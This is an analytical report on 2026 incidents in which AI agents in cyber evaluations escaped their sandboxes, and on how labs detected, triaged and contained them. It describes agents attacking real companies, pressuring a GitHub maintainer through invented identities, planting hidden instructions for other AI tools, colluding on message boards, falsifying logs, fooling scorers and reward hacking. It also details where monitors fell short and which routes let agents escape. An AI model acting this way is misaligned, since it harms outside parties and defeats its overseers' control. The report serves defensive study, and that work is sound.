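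Irregular says that all the later disclosures refer to the same underlying issue and that it came from a single evaluation scenario. This is consistent with the shared name but not with the open internet connection, because Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario and that the fourth came from another challenge. The internet access must therefore have affected at least four of Irregular's tests.

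The companies have not published which setting was wrong or who should have checked it. OpenAI and Anthropic both call the problem a misconfiguration, and Anthropic also attributes the open access to a "misunderstanding" with its partner. Irregular says the access was unintentional. It adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and that it will document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers. Perhaps Anthropic and its partner had different ideas about what the environment should allow, and neither noticed because the prompt described the environment Anthropic expected.

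The companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular emphasises that the model received the target's name and internal network addresses, while Anthropic emphasises that its prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. These statements are compatible, because telling a model where to find the target does not forbid it from looking elsewhere.

Irregular says it did not notice the incidents because it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, logs from a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in. Anthropic's six cases in 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, are consistent with that rate. The explanation is convincing for transcripts but less so for network traffic. Anthropic's runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and any connection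 to a public address from an environment that is supposed to be offline is a warning sign, however rare.

### The UK AI Security Institute: access given on purpose

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, mainly so that they could download tools. It was comparing an existing cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with a new one, and ran seven models 122 times in total. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

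Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs in AISI's tests, compared with six break-ins in 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search. The two figures count different things and come from different tests. But part of the gap is probably due to internet access, since AISI's agents could use the internet from the beginning, whereas Anthropic's agents had to discover that they were online.

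In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

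One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. This involved models from two competing companies and a public website, unlike the sharing on OpenAI's package repository.

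On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the related runs and isolated the machines, a much faster response than OpenAI's on July 19. But the activity was already three days old, and the alert was partly due to luck. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the monitoring that detected this covered AISI's systems in general, not the evaluation specifically.

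AISI's set-up did not define scope properly. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within scope. These flaws cannot fully explain the agents' conduct, because AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

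AISI has found no real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, and a maintainer had to deal with fake contributors. Before publishing on August 4, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It told OpenAI on August 3, six days after the alert.

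### Meta and Moonshot

Meta has given only a brief first-hand account. On August 5 a spokesperson told CNN, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model, Muse Spark 1.1, then exploited a vulnerability in the systems of another company, which Meta did not name. *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that the model had also altered the company's internal environment, but Meta had not confirmed this when ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* compared the cases later that month. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the incident to the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta's model may therefore have attacked the same company as the others, but neither firm has said so.

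A much milder case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. The US firm Frontier Security was testing it with benchmark software from AISI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the researchers expected the environment to block outside access, but the model found that it could reach GitHub, copied the benchmark's public repository and looked up the solutions. On August 8, Frontier clarified that the sandbox had blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable for package maintenance.

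The main harm was to the test result, since the model didn't break into any system. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped it. But developers routinely copy public repositories, so a filter against hacking would be unlikely to block this. Blocking the repository that held the answers would have been more reliable.

The table counts days from the discovery of each incident, because the organisations have published few exact dates for the runs themselves.

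| Case | Kind of flaw | Who noticed | Days until those affected heard | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | Internet left on; fictional target shared a real company's name | Anthropic, in its July search | 3* | User data taken, an account deleted |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Internet reachable with credentials found in the exercise | Anthropic, in its July search | 3* | Package ran on 15 systems; one vendor's database entered |
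| Anthropic: research model | Internet reachable through the target machines | Anthropic, in its July search | 3* | One company's application entered |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Same route; abort command did not work | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR | Not published; at least six months after the run | Administrator access to a third party's machine; one person's information read |
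| OpenAI: model tested by Irregular | Internet left on; shared name | Irregular | Not published; by August 4 | One website exploited |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Internet provided on purpose; unclear scope and some faulty prompts | AISI's security monitoring | 7 at most for GitHub | None found, apart from limited effects |
| ComplexDiscovery: Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Internet left on | Not published | Not published | One company's systems breached |
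| ComplexDiscovery: Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Allowlist left the benchmark's answers reachable | Frontier Security | Nobody outside the test affected | Invalid test result |

\* Anthropic had not yet reached one of the three organisations by July 30.

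## Detecting the use of a flaw and judging how serious it is

A lab can learn that a model has used a flaw from an alert on its network or machines, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions, a later review of transcripts, a score that looks too good, or a call from somebody the model has attacked. Each of these missed something important in 2026. Somebody then has to judge how serious the problem is, and security teams' usual tools for this are designed for flaws found by people.

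### What each signal misses

Network and machine alerts react to events such as a scan for open ports, odd use of a credential or a server that stops responding. All the alerts that led OpenAI's responders to the package repository were of this kind, and so was AISI's. These alerts don't depend on what the model writes about its intentions, but they are weak when a model misuses a route it is allowed to use. In OpenAI's account, agents wrote the first file to the repository on April 20, 68 days before the first alert. OpenAI is now adding decoys that trigger an alert when touched. A model doing its task honestly doesn't need to touch a decoy, so responders should find it harder to dismiss the alert as part of a hacking test.

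Monitors that read reasoning and actions are usually language models themselves, and they can catch a plan before any machine responds to it. The main problem in 2026 was that the labs had not switched them on in the right places. OpenAI had concentrated them on its staff's use of coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and its security work had overlooked third-party evaluations most of all.

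A transcript review can find things that nobody was looking for at the time, though often months late. In August, Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems. AI does most of the reading because there is so much text. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

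The transcripts may be wrong. In at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified part of the record of their tool calls. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were obvious small tests, meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators may have been reading a different copy of the logs. Either way, a network log stored where the agents cannot write to it is a useful check on a transcript.

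An implausible score is the easiest sign to check. A pass on one of the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved would deserve a closer look, as would an answer reached in two tool calls when a legitimate solution takes about eight. But scores reveal only cheating that succeeds. Within hours of setting up their message board, OpenAI's agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. A run can also do serious harm and still fail. The early Opus 4.6 run that broke into a third party's machine ended when its token budget ran out, which looks like any other failure in a table of results. Unsolved tasks are a better place to look than high scores, because 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

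A call from a victim leaves little doubt that something real has happened, but it comes after the harm, if it comes at all. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Hugging Face did notice but didn't know whom to call.

### The labs' tests of their own monitors

After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic ran monitors over the old transcripts to see what the monitors would have caught. OpenAI reports only successes. The chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also tested auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI does not say how many actions auto-review would have missed, and it calls the experiments preliminary.

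Anthropic also published its misses. It tested several monitors on its first three incidents, but not on the fourth. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for attacks would have ended every run within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each run, including many from before the model reached the internet. They would also have blocked the permitted part of the test, so these flags are weak evidence that they can recognise an escape.

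Two narrower monitors give a better idea. The first, auto mode, is a feature of Anthropic's coding product that checks each action before it runs. The second, an offline monitor, reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage and unusual recklessness.

| Model in the incident | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Blocks 55% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |
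| Mythos 5 | Blocks 66% of actions | Flags about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed |
| Research model | Blocks 7% of actions | Flags the run, but probably only because the model put into words the harm it had caused |

At least one of the two monitors would have caught each incident, but only narrowly. Removing the reasoning from the transcript lets the offline monitor catch the Mythos 5 case, where the model's talk of a simulation had misled it. But the monitor would then miss the research model's incident, because the actions looked like an ordinary exercise and only the reasoning revealed the problem. A monitor probably needs to read each transcript both with and without the reasoning. Blocking single actions may not be enough either, since Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar.

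Anthropic also reports that a new blocking classifier catches this behaviour reliably, but it gives no figure. Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it designed the classifier, so an incident that nobody has seen yet will be a more useful test.

### How a bug bounty sorts its reports

Companies that pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities receive many weak, repeated or mistaken reports, so they sort them before engineers start on a repair. The usual steps are:

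1. Reproduce the problem. A member of staff follows the report on a test copy of the system, and asks the finder for more detail if nothing happens.
2. Check for duplicates. Programmes normally pay only the first finder, and a second report of the same vulnerability joins the existing case.
3. Check scope. The programme has to cover the affected system, and the finder has to have kept to its rules.
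4. Rate severity, which decides how soon the repair happens and often how much the finder earns.
5. Assign an owner, meaning the team that can repair the system and must answer for it.

Some reports go through a coordinator, an intermediary between finders and software makers. In *What is SSVC?*, CERT/CC, a long-established US coordinator, sets out the questions it asks when deciding whether to handle a report. CERT/CC declines reports that are not credible, and usually declines those where nobody has contacted the maker yet. It is more likely to step in when several makers are involved or public safety is at stake.

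### What CVSS and SSVC take in and give out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a description of a vulnerability into a number from 0 to 10. Version 4.0, laid out in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, has four groups of inputs. Base inputs describe the vulnerability itself, threat inputs cover what changes over time, environmental inputs describe one user's systems, and supplemental inputs add information without changing the score. Until an analyst fills in the threat and environmental inputs, the calculation uses worst-case values for both.

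MITRE's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026), the public record of a vulnerability in the package repository software that OpenAI used, is an example of scoring under the older version 3.1. An attacker can exploit the vulnerability over a network with a simple attack and no account, but another person must take some action. The attack would not expose data, but it could seriously damage the data's integrity and the service's availability. The vulnerability therefore scores 8.1, which counts as high. Another vulnerability in the same product, recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026), requires no action by anyone else and also exposes data, so it scores 9.8, which is critical. The first record credits an OpenAI employee as the finder, but that doesn't show that a model used the vulnerability.

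The CVSS score measures how bad a vulnerability could be, but *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". NVD rates only the base inputs. When a maker publishes no details about a vulnerability, NVD assumes the worst and assigns a 10, so a top score can reflect a lack of information.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree, and its result is an instruction. In the version that the US cybersecurity agency published, CISA (2022), an analyst answers four questions:

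- Is anyone exploiting the vulnerability? (no evidence, a public demonstration, or active exploitation)
- Can an attacker automate the attack? (no or yes)
- How much control does it give? (partial or total)
- How badly would it affect essential services and people's well-being? (low, medium or high)

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" means repairing the vulnerability on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer watching. "Attend" means involving supervisors and repairing it sooner than normal, and "Act" means involving the leadership and repairing it as soon as possible. If the analyst doesn't know an answer, they must choose the most reasonable assumption instead of answering "unknown".

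The first question, about exploitation, matters most. A vulnerability that an attacker can automate, that gives total control and that has a medium wider effect is rated Track, the lowest of the four outcomes, if there is no evidence of exploitation. The same vulnerability is rated Act, the highest, if exploitation is active. No combination of the other answers leads to Act without active exploitation.

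CISA defines active exploitation as use by "cyber threat actors" in the wild, with credible public reporting. When OpenAI reported a vulnerability to the repository's maker on July 6, OpenAI's agents had already used it to gain administrator access. Read literally, the definition would still rate exploitation as "none", because no public report existed and the attacker was a model under test. A lab should count its own model's use as active, since the attack has been shown to work on a live system.

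CERT/CC's version for organisations that use the software has a similar weakness. One of its questions is how easily an attacker could reach the system from the open internet. OpenAI's repository would have rated well on that question because it sat inside a restricted research network, but the agents attacking it were already inside that network.

### What changes when the finder is a model

A person who reports a vulnerability to a bounty programme has normally stopped using it. A model may still be using it while staff read the alert, and neither CVSS nor SSVC covers this. Models may also confirm a flaw themselves by reproducing it, as they did in the Hugging Face attack long before anyone at OpenAI saw the finding. One agent found a way to make a server reveal data, a second reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of others then joined in.

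Running more copies of a model makes it more likely that at least one will exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, so a lab that ran 100,000 such tests could expect about four. CISA rates control as only partial when total control depends on luck and an attacker cannot reasonably make enough attempts, but a lab that launches tens of thousands of agents on one benchmark makes those attempts itself. Duplicate findings, which are a reason to close a report in a bug bounty, are useful here because they show how readily a model finds the flaw. For example, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

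Copies of a model can also tell each other about a flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, more than 50 agents found OpenAI's message board within a few hours of the first message. Once the attack on Hugging Face gathered pace, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. Findings can outlast the agents that made them. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. Whoever triages such a case has to check what the model left behind and who else can read it.

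Training can reinforce the exploitation of a flaw. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a site that had no option for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far more power over the machine than it should have, took full control and changed the time. It received a reward for this, and similar out-of-bounds probing increased during part of the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

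In such a case, the flaw may be trivial as a security problem because the machine is disposable, but its effect on the model is not trivial. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, including notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The same mistake is common in bug bounties, where it delays a repair, but during training it also lets the model keep learning from the flaw.

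### The labs' new alert and escalation rules

In its August report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are due to pause the experiment. OpenAI was also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert, and on a list of behaviours that would trigger escalation at each level of severity.

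The most important change is putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue, because an ambiguous alert now leads to a pause. But if both periods run to their limit, the pause comes only after an hour. On July 11, OpenAI's agents uploaded the dataset that tricked a Hugging Face server, and 29 minutes later they posted the stolen production credentials for other agents to use.

Anthropic's blocking classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, it blocks the action without waiting for human review, ends the task and alerts a person. Losing one run to a false alarm is minor compared with a break-in, but frequent false alarms would distort the results of a hacking test. For training, Anthropic modified the classifier so that the model would not gain an incentive to evade it.

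Anthropic also asks outside partners who test its models without the usual safeguards to give their monitors the scope of each exercise. That should help with the hardest part of judging a cyber test, which is distinguishing an attack on the target from an attack on an uninvolved third party when both can use the same commands.

### Three cases and the same six questions

CERT/CC encourages organisations to define their own decision points, so a lab could add those that a bounty programme doesn't need. The table answers six questions about each of three cases: the o1 case of 2024, OpenAI's alert of June 27 and the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. The answers use what is known now, including information the responders didn't have.

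| Question | o1, 2024 | June 27 alert | Anthropic's open connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it really happen? | Yes | Yes; responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym | Yes, though Anthropic confirmed it months later |
| Has it happened before? | No earlier case published | Yes; another team saw the message board in late May | Yes, in January, in a run that the first search missed |
| Did the model go out of scope? | Yes, onto the host | Yes, into the repository and the internal network | Yes, into real companies, though the prompt set no limits |
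| Could it harm outsiders? | Unlikely; OpenAI says its infrastructure stayed secure | Yes; agents had already used the repository to reach the internet | Yes, and it already had |
| Is the finder still active, and can copies learn from it? | No; the run ended with the flag | Yes to both | Those runs had ended, but other cyber tests were going on |
| Who has to act? | OpenAI | OpenAI and the repository's maker | Anthropic, Irregular and the affected organisations |

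The later questions separate the three cases much better than the first and third, which any bounty programme would ask, because in every case the event was real and the model had gone where it should not. The o1 case calls for a corrected setting and a working target, but neither is very urgent. Anthropic's case is the only one in which outsiders had already been harmed when staff discovered it, yet there was nothing for CVSS to score because an open connection is not a vulnerability in any product. The urgent tasks were to stop the remaining tests and find out whom the models had attacked.

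The June 27 alert stands out on the fifth question because the responders had identified the message board. They knew that the agents were still running and sharing what they found, which was enough to see that the problem could grow. The new rule would not have allowed the run to continue if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. OpenAI's planned triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents, so the message board alone should now be enough to escalate such an alert.

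## Stopping the run, repairing the environment and testing it again

Once the right people have seen an alert, they have to stop the model, secure what it has touched, repair the environment and decide when testing can start again. The closest thing to an official procedure is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies list collecting evidence first, then shutting down the unwanted activity, then verifying and strengthening containment before any agent resumes.

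That order suits a human intruder whom investigators may want to watch for a while. With a model under test, responders should usually stop the run first. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets while responders were still dealing with the alert. Stopping a run loses some computing time, but the lab can repeat the run later. Deleting the sandbox as well can destroy the evidence, so responders should freeze the machines, cut their network access and copy the logs before deleting anything.

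### The first hours

How much responders need to stop depends on what the agents share. If each agent works in its own sandbox, ending one run may be enough. If the agents can all write to the same server, responders need to stop everything that can reach it, because one agent's discovery remains available to the others after its run ends. OpenAI is developing company-wide tools that halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or test. In July it had no quick way to halt evaluations for a whole family of models, and it took ten days to find the last copy in use.

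Labs should also test their emergency shutdown procedures in advance, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). The early Opus 4.6 model tried eight times to abort its own run with a command that Anthropic had misconfigured, and an operator's stop button can be misconfigured too.

Evidence is most useful when the agents have had no chance to edit it. On July 5, OpenAI preserved the compromised repository's storage before starting a new repository, and this later allowed investigators to reconstruct what had happened in June. When one company owns the test and another owns the model, they also have to agree on who may see the transcripts. Irregular recommends settling this before an incident, since transcripts of a hacking test can contain sensitive material from both companies.

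Responders need to do more than change the password that the lab issued, because agents may have created their own accounts, copied keys into files or obtained new credentials from a service that treats them as authorised users. On July 9, three days after the repair, agents got the rebuilt repository to issue access tokens valid for a year. The Australian guidance favours short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. The short life limits the damage from any credentials that responders fail to find.

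The next step is to look for the same flaw elsewhere. OpenAI's table of events records agents coordinating through a second copy of the package repository as early as June 17, so repairing one server would not have fixed the whole problem. After its mistake with the company name, Irregular now wants to recheck the names in its tests before each run, because a name that belongs to nobody today can become a real website next month.

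### Why closing one hole is weak

OpenAI's repair of July 5 and 6 worked as intended. When agents later tried to become administrators of the rebuilt repository, they failed at first. But they had already reached the internet through a different vulnerability and built a new message board using another ordinary feature of the software.

An episode from July 9 shows how one weak component can undo several good ones. According to OpenAI, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second agent independently did the same that night. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the second agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them through the package repository, which the controls treated as a trusted route.

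The more runs a model gets, the more likely it also is to find a way out. If it has a probability *p* of finding a particular way out in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 1 per cent in a hundred trial runs and about 86 per cent in a campaign of 20,000. Real runs aren't fully independent, and if the agents share what they learn, all of them can use a way out that one of them finds. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise labs to design their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigurations.

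### The BenchJack audit

The best measurements of how well patches hold up come from BenchJack, the automated audit that found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. These are mostly flaws in scoring, so the results carry over to containment only by analogy. Wang and colleagues built the tool around a coding agent, which works in three stages:

1. It maps how the benchmark runs and scores a task, and where the scorer handles material that the tested model controls.
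2. It searches for eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional programs that scan code for known patterns.
3. It builds a working exploit and improves it until it gets the highest score it can without doing the tasks.

The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only information and actions available to a model under test. This rule excludes flaws that look serious but can't be exploited in practice. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the finished exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

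The eight classes are poor separation between the agent and the scorer, answers shipped with the test, scorers that execute the agent's material, AI judges that can be manipulated, loose text matching, gaps in the scoring logic, trust in output that the agent can alter, and excessive permissions. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Poor separation was among the less common classes, but it tended to expose every task, so a team that repairs the most common flaws first may fix the worst ones last.

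Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack audited the patched versions again, only four of the patches had reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, two widely used tests of programming and command-line work, remained highly exploitable. Anyone who tested the patches only by repeating the original exploits would have concluded that nearly all of them had worked.

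Patches held only on benchmarks that already kept the agent well separated from the scorer and scored in a predictable way. Where the agent and the scorer ran in the same process, a patch could not separate them. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "design choices to be undone", which in practice means rebuilding the test.

On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100 per cent to under 10 per cent, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. A stronger model might still find exploits in those two that BenchJack could not. The researchers also chose these four benchmarks because their first patches had held up best. The procedure is still a good one for labs to copy, because the attacker can study each repair before anyone declares it finished.

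### The defence in Singularity-Bench

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) redesigned the environment itself in *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, a benchmark that gives agents six tasks in AI development, such as training a language model or building the software that serves one to users. The scorer has to run a lot of code that the agent wrote, which gives the agent many opportunities to cheat.

The researchers first tested Harbor, a widely used framework that runs the agent in a restricted container and does the scoring in a more privileged one. Three AI models studied the benchmark and proposed attacks, and a fourth carried them out. The researchers list 22 attacks that succeeded against plain Harbor, with at least one on every task. They also list six that succeeded after they added an AI judge that inspected each run using a checklist. The judge sometimes failed because agents could rewrite the logs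 it relied on. In other cases, agents left an innocent explanation, which the judge accepted.

The replacement, called Breakwater, adds five safeguards to Harbor:

- It fingerprints the programs in the environment before and after the agent works, and fails the submission if they differ.
- It passes the agent's calls to AI models through a router that blocks unauthorised ones.
- It stops every process that is still running when the agent's time is up.
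- It records the agent's activity in an external log that the agent can neither read nor change.
- It runs the agent's code in a separate restricted container, away from the judge and the final scoring.

Breakwater caught all the listed attacks. This is encouraging, but the same team devised the attacks and the defence, and the attacks were ones that had worked against the older design. A fairer test would let a new attacker study Breakwater first, as BenchJack does with each patch. The external log is probably the easiest of the five safeguards to adopt elsewhere, and it would help with an investigation even when the others fail.

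### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After its emergency measures in July, OpenAI announced further changes in August, based closely on how its models had escaped. High-risk code from a model must now run in a virtual machine, which isolates it from the host more strongly than a container does. Two independent sets of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of machines, so a model that gets past the first must still get past the second. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach, and blocking high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through them.

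The work on shared services probably matters most, because the package repository was the agents' main way out. Two layers of network control would not have helped if both had trusted the same repository. OpenAI said several of the changes were still under way, including the shutdown tools and a plan to have its own models continuously attack the research environment.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and is asking unreleased models to try to break out of the virtual machines so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. Some of its other defences predate the incidents. In a company-wide security effort that began in April, it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security,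 reliability and privacy work. None of this protected tests that an outside partner ran on its own machines.

### Anthropic's rules for partners

On August 31, Anthropic published practices that it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to. They apply in full to partners that run cyber tests with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. In outline, a partner should:

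1. Run the test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox, and verify this set-up before every evaluation.
2. Have the model being tested look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape.
3. Confirm that the task is solvable in principle.
4. State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope and which are not.
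5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

Under the second and most unusual rule, the model searches for weaknesses in its sandbox while people watch closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside another one, and the model is instructed to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic recommends a long search because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs, and the arithmetic above supports that advice. The search also depends on the model reporting what it finds. A log kept in the outer sandbox would show an escape that the model failed to report, but not a weakness that it noticed and did not exploit. NIST, NSA and CISA would allow AI systems to do this sort of testing only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

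The rule on scope also covers wording. A prompt should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of stating that it has no access. If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but a statement that the model has no access becomes false. Anthropic thinks that this false statement may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. However, the Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

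The rules seem to address the network problems in Anthropic's own four incidents better than the impossible tasks. Verifying the set-up should have exposed the open connections if the check included the target machines. But two of the four models lost their targets partway through, so both tasks could have passed a solvability check at the start. In those two cases, a check that the target was still running and a working abort command would have been more useful.

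The one permitted connection, the agent's link to its own model provider, also needs attention. Zhou and colleagues found that agents could misuse it to call other models for help, which is why Breakwater has a router. In an informal run of an earlier version of the benchmark, an agent broke the rules in much the same way without being told to cheat.

### When the environment is repaired but the model has changed

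Patching the server doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that was rewarded during training for using a flaw can keep the habit after the flaw is fixed. The agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet route were open. That doesn't prove that the training caused the behaviour, but it is a good reason to ask, whenever a flaw is found in a training environment, which models were trained with the flaw present and for how long.

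Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and one remedy is to resume from a checkpoint made before the problem began. Anthropic did this in February, discarding three days of training on Mythos Preview. Besides writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, the model had learned to pile on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic also had to change the environments, because otherwise the restored model would have met the same incentives and could have learned the same behavior again.

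A rollback loses little training only if somebody notices the problem quickly, and by the spring Anthropic's teams were producing training environments faster than reviewers could vet them. Anthropic also found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which developers try to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them.

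During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and approved again before another training run could use it. The figure is high for a company that had been screening for such problems for several model generations. The pause helped by giving the environments' owners time to test and fix them while nothing they depended on was changing.

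Anthropic says some flawed environments still slip through, even after the freeze, and suspects that they contributed to the summer's incidents. It has since tested this suspicion by deliberately training a model on flawed environments. After July, it paused higher-risk training environments for several more weeks. OpenAI is setting thresholds to determine whether staff in future training runs contain a problem at once, correct it during the run or leave it until the next one.

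### Deciding when to resume

The pauses of 2026 differed greatly in length and in what had to happen before they ended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the longest pause in the table. AISI used it to strengthen its security with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

| Organisation and activity | Length of pause | In place before the restart |
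|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cyber evaluations, early July | About two days | Known routes blocked, shared credential withdrawn, agents' requests restricted |
| Anthropic: internal cyber evaluations | "Briefly"; over by August 31 | Blocking classifier, review of recent transcripts, stronger isolation |
| Anthropic: partners' cyber evaluations | Over by August 31 | The partner practices |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training | Several weeks; some environments still paused on August 31 | Classifier adapted for training |
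| AISI: highest-risk cyber evaluations | About two months | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, reassessed test design |

Of the restarts in the table, only OpenAI's in early July relied mainly on closing the holes that responders had just found. The others added monitoring that could catch an escape by a new route, which is a much better basis for resuming. AISI also revisited the design of the tests, where unclear scope and faulty prompts had contributed to the problem.

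Most of these conditions are measures to install. A lab could add a condition about results, borrowed from BenchJack. Testing would resume once a capable model had studied the repaired environment and failed to escape it, over a number of attempts chosen with the number of planned runs in mind. This would take time and could never prove that the environment is safe, but on July 7 it would probably have been a better guide than the previous day's three rejected connections. Whoever approves the restart should also know everything the responders know.

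### Should tests have internet access?

Many of the repairs cut models off from the internet, and some evaluators think this goes too far. Real attackers use the internet to research their targets and find tools. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose realism without controlled access, which would defeat the purpose of testing a model before criminals can misuse it. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, says in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that evaluators have to get models as close as possible to the threat they are trying to measure. If a test without internet access makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too little protection.

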